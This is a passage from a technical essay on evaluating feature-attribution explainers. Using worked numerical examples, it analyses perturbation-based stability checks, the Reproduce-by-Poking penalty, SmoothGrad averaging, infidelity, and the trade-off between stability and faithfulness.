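2. Run only the model, without the explainer, at magnitudes that double each time, such as 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.32 standard deviations. Record how often the label changes and, if possible, how far the inputs are from the training data. With 1,000 draws at each of these seven magnitudes, this takes only 7,000 model calls.
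3. Fix the range before comparing any explainers. It should include the errors expected in use and stop where most draws change the label or look unrealistic.
4. Run every explainer on the same perturbed inputs, with n large enough for the rarest change that matters. For six features, seven magnitudes and n = 58, this takes 2,437 explanations per explainer, or about 41 minutes at 1,000 model calls per explanation and 1,000 calls per second.
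5. Plot δ against the magnitude, with the acceptance rate on the same graph. If δ doubles whenever the noise doubles, the attribution changes smoothly. If it stays near zero and then climbs steeply, there is a kink or a split point at about that distance. If it levels off above zero as the noise shrinks, explainer noise is the likely cause, and if it falls as the noise grows, the discarded draws may be hiding the changes.
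6. Report the whole curve for each explainer. Where two curves cross, give the magnitude at which they do so, because neither explainer is more stable over the full range.

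## Separating real change from instability that the check adds

Explainers that sample randomly, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, can give different attributions for the same input on different runs. This variation adds to δ and can make a stable attribution look unstable.

### The floor under δ

Suppose repeated runs on one unchanged input give normally distributed scores with standard deviation η. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2·η and an average absolute value of 2η/√π, or about 1.13η. With η = 0.1, a check that perturbs nothing gives a δ of about 0.113, which is the lowest value the tester can expect for any feature.

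In the small model, 5% noise on x1 changes its correct score by 0.12 on average. The check adds variation of 0.113 that is independent of this real change, so their squares add, and the check returns √(0.12² + 0.113²), or about 0.165. For x2, the real deviation is 0.04 and the check returns 0.12. The model ignores x3, so its real deviation is 0, but the check returns 0.113. A tester who saw only these results would think x2 and x3 were about equally unstable.

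The floor has to be measured for each model and dataset. When Conti and colleagues repeatedly ran SHAP and LIME on a random forest, SHAP returned practically identical scores every time on the diabetes and customer churn datasets. Its scores varied on the heart disease and mobile phone datasets, and LIME's varied on all four.

Explainer noise can hide a real deviation without making the feature ranking unreliable. Conti and colleagues calculate a distance between two features' score distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separate). For normal distributions with the same standard deviation η and means that differ by Δ, the distance is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2η) and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With η = 0.1, two features whose scores differ by 0.1 have a distance of only 0.55. The scores 3, 1 and 0 are at least 1 apart, so their distances are almost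 exactly 1 and the noise is very unlikely to change their order. An attribution is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose pairwise distances all reach a chosen threshold.

### Why more perturbations do not repair a noisy start

Reproduce-by-Poking compares every perturbed run with the same first run, so an error in the first run enters all n comparisons. As n grows, δ for x3 settles at about 0.20 if the first run gives x3 a score of 0.2 instead of 0, and at 0.08 if the first run is exactly right. The tester can't tell from the size of n which case occurred.

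For x3, the standard error of δ is 52% of its average at n = 3 and 37% at n = 58, and it never falls below 36%. With an explainer that has no noise of its own, the same increase in n reduces the error for x1 from 44% to 10%.

### Four remedies

The first remedy is a control with zero noise. The tester runs the explainer n more times on the unchanged input, with a new random seed each time, and calculates δ as usual. If the control gives 0.113 and the perturbed inputs give 0.165, the real deviation is about √(0.165² − 0.113²) = 0.12. Subtracting the two values directly would give 0.05, which is far too low.

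The result of a single control is uncertain, so a tester who needs a firm answer can run 19 controls. If the perturbation has no effect, the perturbed δ is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values, so it has a 5% chance of being the highest. At n = 3 this takes 57 extra explanations, but the same controls can be used for every feature.

Averaging the starting attribution over several runs reduces the error that the comparisons share. With ten runs, the lower limit on the standard error for x3 falls from 36% to about 6%. The floor falls only from 0.113 to 0.084, because each perturbed run still has its own error. All features share the same nine extra runs, so checking six features at n = 3 takes 28 explanations instead of 19.

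Using the same random seed for the original and the perturbed input makes the explainer draw matching samples around both, so much of the error cancels. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the floor falls to 0.036. Less of the error cancels if the explainer decides how many samples to draw as it runs, because the two runs then stop drawing matching samples. A shared seed makes the zero-noise control useless, because two runs on the same input with the same seed agree exactly, even though the explainer noise remains for anyone who uses another seed. *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) treats the seed as a setting, like the sample size, and shows attribution maps for three seeds side by side.

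A tester can get most of these benefits by pairing the seeds. The tester runs the explainer on the original input with seeds 1 to n, then compares the explanation of the kth perturbed input with the original explanation from seed k. The comparisons no longer share the error of a single original run, and the n original runs also show how large the explainer noise is. For six features at n = 3, this takes 21 explanations, two more than the standard procedure.

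The last remedy is to draw more samples inside the explainer. It requires the most computation, because halving η takes four times as many samples in every run. The table shows the long-run δ under each remedy that lowers the floor.

| Procedure | δ for x1 | δ for x3 |
|---|---|---|
| One starting run, new seeds | 0.165 | 0.113 |
| Starting attribution averaged over 10 runs | 0.146 | 0.084 |
| Four times as many samples per run | 0.132 | 0.056 |
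| Same seed, errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| No explainer noise | 0.120 | 0 |

### What the error does to the adjusted scores

The adjustment in Reproduce-by-Poking only rescales the first score, including any error in it. If the explainer gives x3 a score of 0.1, the default λ of 0.1 reduces it only to about 0.099. A λ of 10 would divide x3's score by about 2.13 on average, but it would divide the score of x1, the most important feature, by about 2.65.

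Even with an exact explainer, a large λ and a small n can change the order of the features from one run to the next. Suppose a model computes 3·x1 + 2.5·x2, and the tester checks occlusion at (1, 1) with 5% noise. The scores are always 3 and 2.5, and the long-run deviations are 0.12 and 0.10. With λ = 10 and separate noise draws for each feature, the adjusted scores should be about 1.36 and 1.25, but x2 ranks above x1 in about 39% of runs at n = 3 and about 12% at n = 58. With λ = 0.1 this almost never happens, and using the same draws for both features prevents it at any λ.

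A large λ also removes the differences that the attribution is supposed to show. In a linear model with a zero baseline and noise proportional to each feature's value, δ is proportional to the score, so the adjusted scores of all features with positive scores approach the same number as λ grows. This happens in the original small model, where the adjusted scores also stop adding up to the output.

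| λ | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.96 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

At λ = 10, nearly half of the output is not attributed to any feature. Multiplying both scores by 4/2.08 restores the sum but gives 2.63 for x1 and 1.38 for x2, even though removing x2 lowers the output by exactly 1. This is a substantial loss for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which users often choose because the scores add up.

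### Whether the method adds instability

Tan and colleagues tested different values of n and the noise magnitude, and concluded that the method works "without introducing additional significant instability in attribution results". But they tracked only the average Inversion Score in those tests, not how much the adjusted scores for a single input change when someone repeats the procedure.

For an exact explainer, the relative spread of an adjusted score between runs is roughly the relative error of δ multiplied by λδ/(1 + λδ). At n = 3, where the relative error of δ is 44%, the adjusted score of x1 in the small model has a spread of 0.5% at λ = 0.1 and 24% at λ = 10. Occlusion with a fixed replacement value gives the same scores in every run before the adjustment, so the check causes all of this variation.

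The claim is therefore probably right for the default λ and scores of ordinary size. But the largest reported gain in faithfulness would require a δ of about 37, and the spread would then be about 34%. The method seems unlikely to have both a large effect on individual attributions and almost no instability at n = 3.

Testing this directly would take little compute. One could run the whole procedure 20 times on each of 50 inputs, with new seeds each time, and compare the spread and ranking of the adjusted scores with those of the original scores. If the explainer is random, the original scores need the same 20 runs, because they already vary from run to run.

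### Averaging instead of penalising

Reproduce-by-Poking uses the perturbed runs only to decide how much to shrink the first score. An older method averages the scores from those runs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add noise to every pixel of an image, calculate the gradient for each noisy copy, and take the mean:

smoothed score = (g(x + ε₁) + … + g(x + εₙ)) / n

Here g is the gradient of the class score and each ε is a new draw of normal noise. They suspected that gradients look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. As evidence, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that looked identical and had the same predicted class, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way.

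*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. The maps were judged by eye because there were no correct answers to compare them with, and the best noise level depended on the image. The paper also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in an ordinary gradient map may accurately show what the network uses.

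Unlike the penalty, averaging reduces explainer noise. With η = 0.1, averaging over 50 copies lowers the standard deviation of x3's score from 0.1 to 0.014. In the small model, the averaged occlusion scores still approach (3, 1, 0) as the number of noisy copies grows, so their sum approaches 4.

The two methods also behave differently at a kink, such as the one at x = 1 in the neuron max(0, x − 1). The table uses noise of 0.1 and enough draws for the averages to settle. For simplicity, the penalty columns include every draw, whatever the model predicts for it.

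| x | Gradient | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 10 | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

The penalty lowers the score above the kink but cannot raise the zeros below it, so the jump remains. The score just above x = 1 is 0.95 with λ = 0.1 and 0.17 with λ = 10. Averaging replaces the jump with a gradual rise, but it gives a positive score at x = 0.90, where a very small change in x has no effect on the output.

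That positive score is correct for a smoothed version of the model, whose output is the original model's average output over the noisy inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that the average gradient is the exact gradient of this smoothed model. At x = 0.90 the neuron outputs 0, but its smoothed version outputs about 0.008, and that output rises with x. The average is the smoothed model's gradient only if we keep the gradients' signs when averaging. If half the copies give +1 and half give −1, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1, which is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Sarpong and Commey also describe VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between copies. Showing that map beside the average keeps instability separate from importance, whereas the penalty combines them in one number.

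### When smoothing improves both stability and faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues prove that if any explainer's scores are averaged over nearby inputs, the max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original attribution over those inputs. The proof requires the weights in the average to follow the same pattern around every input, as they do with normal noise.

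Smoothing reduces the gradient's largest changes, but it can make the gradient less stable at other inputs. At x = 0.90, moving the neuron's input by up to 0.05 never changes the unsmoothed gradient, so its max-sensitivity is 0. The smoothed gradient rises from 0.16 to 0.31 over the same distance, so its max-sensitivity is 0.15. The theorem's limit here is 0.24 because some nearby inputs are close to the kink.

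The second theorem concerns infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how perturbations change the output. It limits the infidelity of the smoothed attribution to the average infidelity nearby, multiplied by

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

C₁ is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies much less across nearby inputs than the explanation's errors do. C₂ is at most 1, and is small if the errors at nearby inputs have opposite signs and cancel. If C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.5 and smoothing at least halves the average infidelity. If C₂ = 0.8 instead, the multiplier is 1.33 and the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

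Yeh and colleagues' condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too loose, because the multiplier is negative whenever C₁ is above 1/4, and infidelity cannot be negative. Both constants are maximums over all inputs, so it would be hard to confirm in advance that a real network meets the conditions.

They construct an example in which smoothing clearly helps. At any point, a function of a and b rises with only one of them, and the one it rises with alternates as the distance between a and b changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b doesn't matter. Yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase of 2.

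In their experiments on MNIST, smoothing improved both measures for all three explainers they tried. Lower is better in both columns.

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Attribution designed to minimise infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 |

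These are averages over 50 images. Each smoothed attribution used 200 copies with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, twice the sensitivity test's radius of 0.1. In the last row, the most stable attribution was not the most faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. A tester who chose the radius by stability alone would therefore smooth too much.

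The gains were less consistent on colour images, where the scores were multiplied by the input. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, smoothing the gradient left max-sensitivity at 1.15 and reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94. On ImageNet, it roughly halved max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed infidelity, from 0.25 to 0.24.

Yeh and colleagues also asked 16 people to work out from an attribution whether a model had relied on a picture or on its caption. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 50% with the smoothed gradient, which is no better than guessing. With the attribution designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

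### What smoothing costs

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat smoothing as a filter that removes fine detail from the explanation. If the model relies on that detail, the smoothed explanation leaves out part of what the model does. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, and estimate it from the change in how much fine detail the explanation contains.

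| Model | Detail in the gradient map | After SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with ReLU units, which have a sharp kink | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same CNN design with smooth units | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Smoothing therefore changes the explanation a lot for some networks and hardly at all for others. By definition, the ordinary gradient has a gap of zero, so any smoothing counts as a loss. This is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' finding that smoothing lowers infidelity, because the two measures concern changes of different sizes. The ordinary gradient is exact for an infinitesimal change in the input, but an average gradient can better predict the effect of the larger changes used to measure infidelity.

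In 2026, Myana and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 samples on six image classifiers. On all six, its max-sensitivity was 5 to 17 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, and it matched object outlines better. But it did worse on all six in tests that add or remove pixels in order of their attribution scores. On ResNet101, for example, the insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. The stability ranking also reversed on that network when measured by relative input stability, where lower is better, with SmoothGrad at 102 and Integrated Gradients at 30.

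The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because SmoothGrad here averages ordinary gradients, while Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline. Comparing Integrated Gradients with and without smoothing would be fairer, but with 200 steps for each of 50 noisy copies, each smoothed explanation takes 10,000 passes through the model instead of 200.

The noisy copies can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad's noise can push up to 12.6% of pixel values outside the valid range. For example, a black pixel is already at the bottom of the range, so half of all noise draws push it below.

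Another option is to make the model smoother. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to mislead it. Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced that side effect, and people rated the resulting explanations as more trustworthy.

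## Why an inverted explanation can pass the check and a faithful one fail

With enough perturbations, sensible noise and an exact explainer, a forward perturbation check accurately measures how much an attribution changes. A small change is not always a good sign, because an explainer can keep its scores constant by ignoring the input, and a faithful explainer has to change its scores when the model uses the input differently.

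### An explainer that uses only the label

Suppose an explainer looks up the predicted class and returns (3, 1, 0.8) for every input in class 1 and (0, 0, 0) for every input in class 0. At (1, 1, 1) the scores for x1 and x2 happen to be right, but the 0.8 for x3 is wrong because the model ignores x3. Under Tan and colleagues' definition, this explainer is fully inverted because inputs with the same output always get the same scores.

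The check keeps only perturbed inputs with the original label, and the explainer returns the same scores for all of them. The deviation is therefore 0 for every feature, and Reproduce-by-Poking divides every score by 1. No choice of n, σ or λ changes this result. At (0.34, 1, 1), about 35% of the draws on x1 change the label, and the explanation changes with it, but the check discards those draws. Keeping them would help only near the boundary.

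The same argument applies to any explainer whose scores depend only on the output. If the prediction is a number and the tester accepts small changes in it, such an explainer's scores can change, but they may change less than correct scores do. In the table, the small model's score is the prediction, and the noise draws are again +0.04, −0.06 and +0.02.

| Explainer | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | δ for x1 | δ for x2 | δ for x3 |
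|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, which is correct | (3, 1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average of occlusion and the label-only scores | (3, 1, 0.4) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Equal split of the output between x1 and x3 | (2, 0, 2) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-only | (3, 1, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct explainer has the largest deviations. The second row shows that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases, and that an explainer's deviation shrinks as it relies more on the label-only scores.

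### Constant explanations and the non-triviality condition

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, which they call vacuous, is the least sensitive possible on all the related measures of sensitivity. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, make the same point about the local Lipschitz ratio, by which an explainer that gives every input the same explanation is perfectly stable, however wrong that explanation is. Sengupta and colleagues prove that even a list of random numbers, drawn once and returned for every input, satisfies three of their four axioms of reliability, failing only the one about duplicated features.

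An ordinary explainer can also be stable without being very informative. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Sengupta and colleagues measured a reliability index of 0.992 for Integrated Gradients under noise. But the attribution maps mainly highlighted edges, and removing pixels in order of their scores did not steadily lower the model's output.

To exclude constant explanations, Sengupta and colleagues recommend using the index together with a separate condition that the explanation be non-trivial or useful. They call an explanation non-trivial if it varies with the input and the model. A constant explanation fails this test, but the label-only explainer passes because its scores differ between the two classes and depend on which class the model predicts.

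A test of usefulness may not exclude it either. Sengupta and colleagues measured usefulness by how well an explainer's top-ranked features predict the target, using R², where 1 is a perfect prediction. A constant explainer scored about 0, a control called "LabelOnly" scored 0.73, and the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.87. But LabelOnly was far more stable over time, with a drift of 0.59 against 3.87. A user who required an R² of at least 0.7 and then chose the more stable explainer would choose LabelOnly.

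An explainer could meet even a stricter condition, that the scores vary among inputs with the same prediction, by adding 0.01·x3 to each label-only score. This would not make the explanation more faithful.

### How the penalty falls on the wrong features

In a linear model, noise of a given size changes a feature's correct contribution in proportion to the feature's weight, so x1's deviation is three times x2's. Reproduce-by-Poking therefore gives the largest penalty to the feature that most influences the output.

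A false score that never changes gets no penalty. Suppose an explainer gives x1 and x2 their correct contributions at every input but always gives x3, which the model does not use, a score of 0.8. At (1, 1, 1), the deviations are 0.12, 0.04 and 0, so a penalty with λ = 10 changes the scores from (3, 1, 0.8) to about (1.36, 0.71, 0.8), and x3 now ranks above x2, which the model does use. x3 overtakes x2 once λ exceeds 6.25, and x1 once λ exceeds about 22.9. Its share of the total rises from 17% with no penalty to 28% at λ = 10 and 65% at λ = 100.

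At the default λ of 0.1, the share of x3 also rises, but only from 16.7% to 16.8%. The size of this increase depends on the output's units. After the conversion from thousands of dollars to dollars in the earlier example, the default penalty gives attributions of about (231, 200, 800), and the ignored feature has by far the largest.

Percentage changes solve part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues use them to compare explainers whose scores have very different sizes. If the penalty used δ divided by the size of the score, x1 and x2 would both have a relative deviation of 0.04 and keep their 3-to-1 ratio. But x3's false score would still have a deviation of 0, so with λ = 10 the result would be (2.14, 0.71, 0.8), and x3 would still overtake x2.

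The penalty also depends on which correct attribution the explainer returns. The gradient of the small model is (3, 1, 0) at every input, so its deviation is 0 and the penalty leaves it unchanged. Occlusion returns the same numbers at (1, 1, 1), but they are contributions, which change with the input, so the penalty shrinks them. Both attributions are correct but measure different quantities, so the difference in their stability doesn't show which is more faithful.

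### Problems in the theorems

Tan and colleagues offer proofs that the Inversion Score measures inversion and that Reproduce-by-Poking reduces it. The first proof contradicts their definition. They define inversion as greatest when the attribution does not vary with the input, but in the appendix they conclude that the Inversion Score is proportional to how strongly the attribution varies with the input. The label-only explainer would then have an Inversion Score of 0, although it is fully inverted by their definition.

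One step in the proof treats R, the reliance on outputs, as proportional to the size of the changes in the scores. But R is calculated from correlations, which stay the same if all the changes double.

The two definitions of R also lead to opposite verdicts. In the main text, R is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output, averaged over features. In the appendix, it is 1 minus that average. For occlusion on the small model, the scores for x1 and x2 change exactly in step with the output, so their correlations are 1. For the label-only explainer, the scores are constant within a class, so the correlations are undefined. The table counts undefined correlations as 0 and scales the features' effects so that the largest is 1.

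| Definition of R | Inversion Score for occlusion | Inversion Score for the label-only explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (main text) | 49% | 22% |
| 1 minus correlation (appendix) | 26% | 74% |

Only the appendix definition gives the inverted explainer the worse score. It also better fits one of the published results, an R of 0 for SHAP on a linear regression, where correct SHAP scores change exactly in step with the output.

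That definition undermines the next theorem, which holds that Reproduce-by-Poking always lowers R. Tan and colleagues argue that the penalty reduces the correlation and therefore R, but if R is 1 minus the correlation, a lower correlation raises R. The correlation also may not fall, because it does not change if the original and perturbed scores have the same divisor.

Another theorem states that the method always increases faithfulness, F, but the small model is a counterexample. In the main text's formula, F is the average of the features' effects on the output, weighted by their scores. The effects here are 3, 1 and 0. With the correct scores (3, 1, 0), F is (3·3 + 1·1)/4 = 2.5, or 0.83 after scaling the largest effect to 1. With λ = 10, the scores become (1.36, 0.71, 0) and F falls to 0.77, because the penalty moves weight away from the feature with the largest effect. When x3 has the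 false score of 0.8, the drop is larger, from 0.69 to 0.56. The published proof is circular because it assumes that the adjustment brings the scores closer to the features' effects.

In their last theorem, on planted features, Tan and colleagues state that the adjusted score of a feature that does not influence the model approaches zero if its deviation is large or its effect on the output is close to zero. But the adjusted score is a / (1 + λδ), which has no term for the effect on the output, so a zero effect cannot by itself drive the score to zero, as the constant 0.8 on x3 shows. A large deviation can, but at the default λ, δ would have to be 90 to reduce 0.8 to 0.08.

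### What the check does catch

The check still has some use, because some false scores do fluctuate. In the model 3·x1 + x2 + 0.001·sin(1000·x3), the last term adds or subtracts at most 0.001, so x3 hardly matters. But its gradient is cos(1000·x3), which swings between −1 and 1 over tiny changes in x3. At (1, 1, 1), an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input gives x3 a score of 0.56, more than half the score of x2.

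With 5% noise, the deviation is about 0.74 for x3, 0.12 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. Setting λ to 10 reduces the score of x3 from 0.56 to 0.07 and leaves x1 at 1.36 and x2 at 0.71. Here the check detects a real fault that repeated runs on the unchanged input would miss, because this explainer is deterministic. The check can also detect false scores caused by too few random samples, although repeated runs would reveal those too.

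Tan and colleagues expect planted features to behave like x3 in this example. They reason that a planted feature has no causal relationship with the output, so its score should be highly sensitive to perturbations. But the missing causal link determines how the output responds to changes in the feature, not how the explainer's score responds to them.

Suppose someone planted x3 to equal the score, so that x3 is 4 at (1, 1, 1), and an explainer that fitted a line to the planted data gives x3 a score equal to its value. Noise of 5% changes this false score by 0.16 on average, or 4% of its size. The correct score for x1 also changes by 4% of its size, so the penalty would reduce the false score by as much as a correct score of 4. The penalty reduces a false score relative to a true one only if the false score has the larger deviation.

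Some evidence also suggests that, among ordinary explainers, the more stable ones are more useful. Sengupta and colleagues trained linear models to forecast electricity demand from each explainer's top-ranked features. R² was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, 0.33 for permutation importance and 0.10 for random scores, and they report that explainers with higher reliability did better. This is plausible for explainers designed to measure the model's behaviour, since noise makes their scores less stable and less accurate. The pattern does not apply to explainers that are stable because they ignore the input, such as the constant one in the same paper.

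*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader defence, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, but its own example shows the limits of this argument. A translation model renders "the doctor" in Spanish with a masculine article, and researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both interpretations hold on every similar sentence, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from the profession. Researchers can only tell which is right by testing sentences about female doctors or men in other professions, and small perturbations of the original sentences may never produce one. Lee and colleagues conclude that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient.

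### Where a faithful explanation has to change

Reproducibility, in the sense of similar scores for similar inputs, is not always necessary either. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change wherever the model behaves differently, even if the predicted label stays the same. They trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles, then perturbed individual points. All the perturbed copies kept their predicted class, but the network represented some of them internally in a way that was far from its representation of the original point and close to its representations of the other class.

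A model can behave differently after a perturbation even if its output stays the same. Suppose a model returns 4·x1 if x3 is at least 0.5 and 4·x2 otherwise. At (1, 1, 0.51), occlusion correctly gives (4, 0, 0). If x3 falls to 0.49, the output is still 4, but the correct attribution is now (0, 4, 0). Noise of 5% on x3 causes this switch in about 35% of draws, and a check that compares whole attributions would measure a change of 5.7, which is larger than the magnitude of the original attribution. Reproduce-by-Poking would miss the switch because it compares only the perturbed feature's score, and x3 has a score of 0 both before and after.

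Laugel and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Two nearby inputs can be closest to different parts of the decision boundary, in which case their explanations should differ. They conclude that a high instability value may reflect only the shape of the boundary, and that stability still lacks a proper definition.

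An explainer that satisfies completeness cannot be stable where the model's output jumps. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, and Yeh and colleagues call it one of the most commonly adopted axioms. If the output jumps by J between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, the sum of the scores must also jump by J. With d features, at least one score then changes by J/d or more, and the whole attribution changes by at least J/√d in Euclidean length.

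For example, a decision tree with three features might give class 1 a probability of 0.9 when x1 is below 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise. The predicted label is the same on both sides, so the check keeps perturbations that cross the split. The scores must fall by 0.3 in total however small the step, so for a step of 0.001 the local Lipschitz ratio is at least 173.

An explainer can avoid the jump by giving up completeness. The gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at the splits, where it does not exist. An explainer that returned this gradient would be almost perfectly stable but provide no information about the tree.

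### Trading stability against faithfulness

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the conflict between faithfulness and stability as an optimisation problem. They mainly measure unfaithfulness as the squared difference between the scores and the model's gradient, and instability as the squared difference between the scores of similar inputs. The user weights each measure, and the method finds the scores that minimise the weighted sum.

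For example, the neuron max(0, x − 1) has gradient 0 at x = 0.95 and 1 at x = 1.05. Suppose these are the only two inputs to explain, and k is the weight on instability relative to unfaithfulness. If the sum counts the pair once, the scores that minimize it are k/(1 + 2k) at x = 0.95 and (1 + k)/(1 + 2k) at x = 1.05.

| k | Score at 0.95 | Score at 1.05 | Difference between scores | Total squared error against the gradient |
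|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

As k grows, both scores approach 0.5, which is wrong at both inputs. Tadesse and colleagues also consider simplicity and smoothness (giving similar scores to related features, such as neighbouring pixels). They note that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model's gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. Their measure of faithfulness, like the explanation gap, treats any departure from the gradient as a loss, so the conflict may be milder with infidelity as the measure instead.

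The right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when predicting how the model would respond to changed inputs. A lender who must give the actual reasons for a refusal is closer to the auditing case, so extra stability is a poor reason to accept less accurate scores.

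Correlated features create a related conflict. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Stable" here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, not when noise is added to the input, and "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features. If two features carry the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, so a ranking that stays the same across models must either be wrong about some of them or leave the two features tied.

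Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings. They propose averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the reversal rate to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied.

A forward perturbation check on one model cannot detect whether another training run would rank the features differently. Suppose a fourth feature, x4, equals x1 throughout the training data. One training run produces the model 3·x1 + x2, and another produces 3·x4 + x2. Both models make the same predictions on that data, and their correct attributions have the same deviations under the same noise draws, but they rank different features first. Averaging the two attributions gives x1 and x4 equal importance,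 which is not true of either model. If an applicant's record contains an error in x1 but not in x4, correcting it could reverse a refusal by the first model but would have no effect on the second. The applicant cannot learn from the averaged ranking which model the lender used.

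## Testing dependence on the input directly

An explainer that always gives x3 a score of 0.8 passes a forward perturbation check because the score never changes. Comparing the score with the model's output shows that the score is wrong, because the output stays the same when x3 changes and the correct score is therefore zero. Output tests all make this kind of comparison, but they differ in which features the tester changes, by how much, and whether they check the size of the scores or only their order.

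### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues treat an attribution as a forecast of how the output will respond to a change in the input. The tester subtracts a random change I from the input x and compares the actual fall in the output with the fall that the scores predict:

Infidelity = E[(I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here f is the model's output, a is the list of scores, and I·a is the sum of each feature's change times its score. E is the average over the random changes. An infidelity of zero means every forecast was exact.

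In the three-feature model, the output falls by 3·I₁ + I₂. The scores (3, 1, 0) predict exactly this fall, so their infidelity is zero. The scores (3, 1, 0.8) predict an extra 0.8·I₃, which gives a squared error of 0.64·I₃². With independent noise of σ = 0.05 on each feature, I₃² averages 0.0025, so the infidelity is 0.0016.

| Attribution at (1, 1, 1) | Infidelity | Share of the output's variance |
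|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0), correct | 0 | 0% |
| (3, 1, 0.8), label-only | 0.0016 | 6% |
| (2, 0, 2), equal split between x1 and x3 | 0.015 | 60% |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.025 | 100% |
| (0, 0, 4) | 0.065 | 260% |

The last column divides the infidelity by the variance of the output changes, 0.025, so the result doesn't depend on units. A value above 100% means that the attribution predicts these changes less accurately than assuming no change would.

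The test also takes little compute. With 200 random changes, it needs 201 model calls and one explanation, and it estimates the 0.0016 to within about 10%. A forward perturbation check of three features at n = 3 needs ten explanations, or 10,000 model calls if the explainer makes 1,000 calls per explanation.

The infidelity formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so the scores must be slopes, but occlusion and SHAP return contributions. At (2, 1, 1), the correct contributions are (6, 1, 0), and their infidelity is 0.0225, almost as high as that of a list of zeros. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers the slopes, (3, 1, 0). Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing slopes with contributions.

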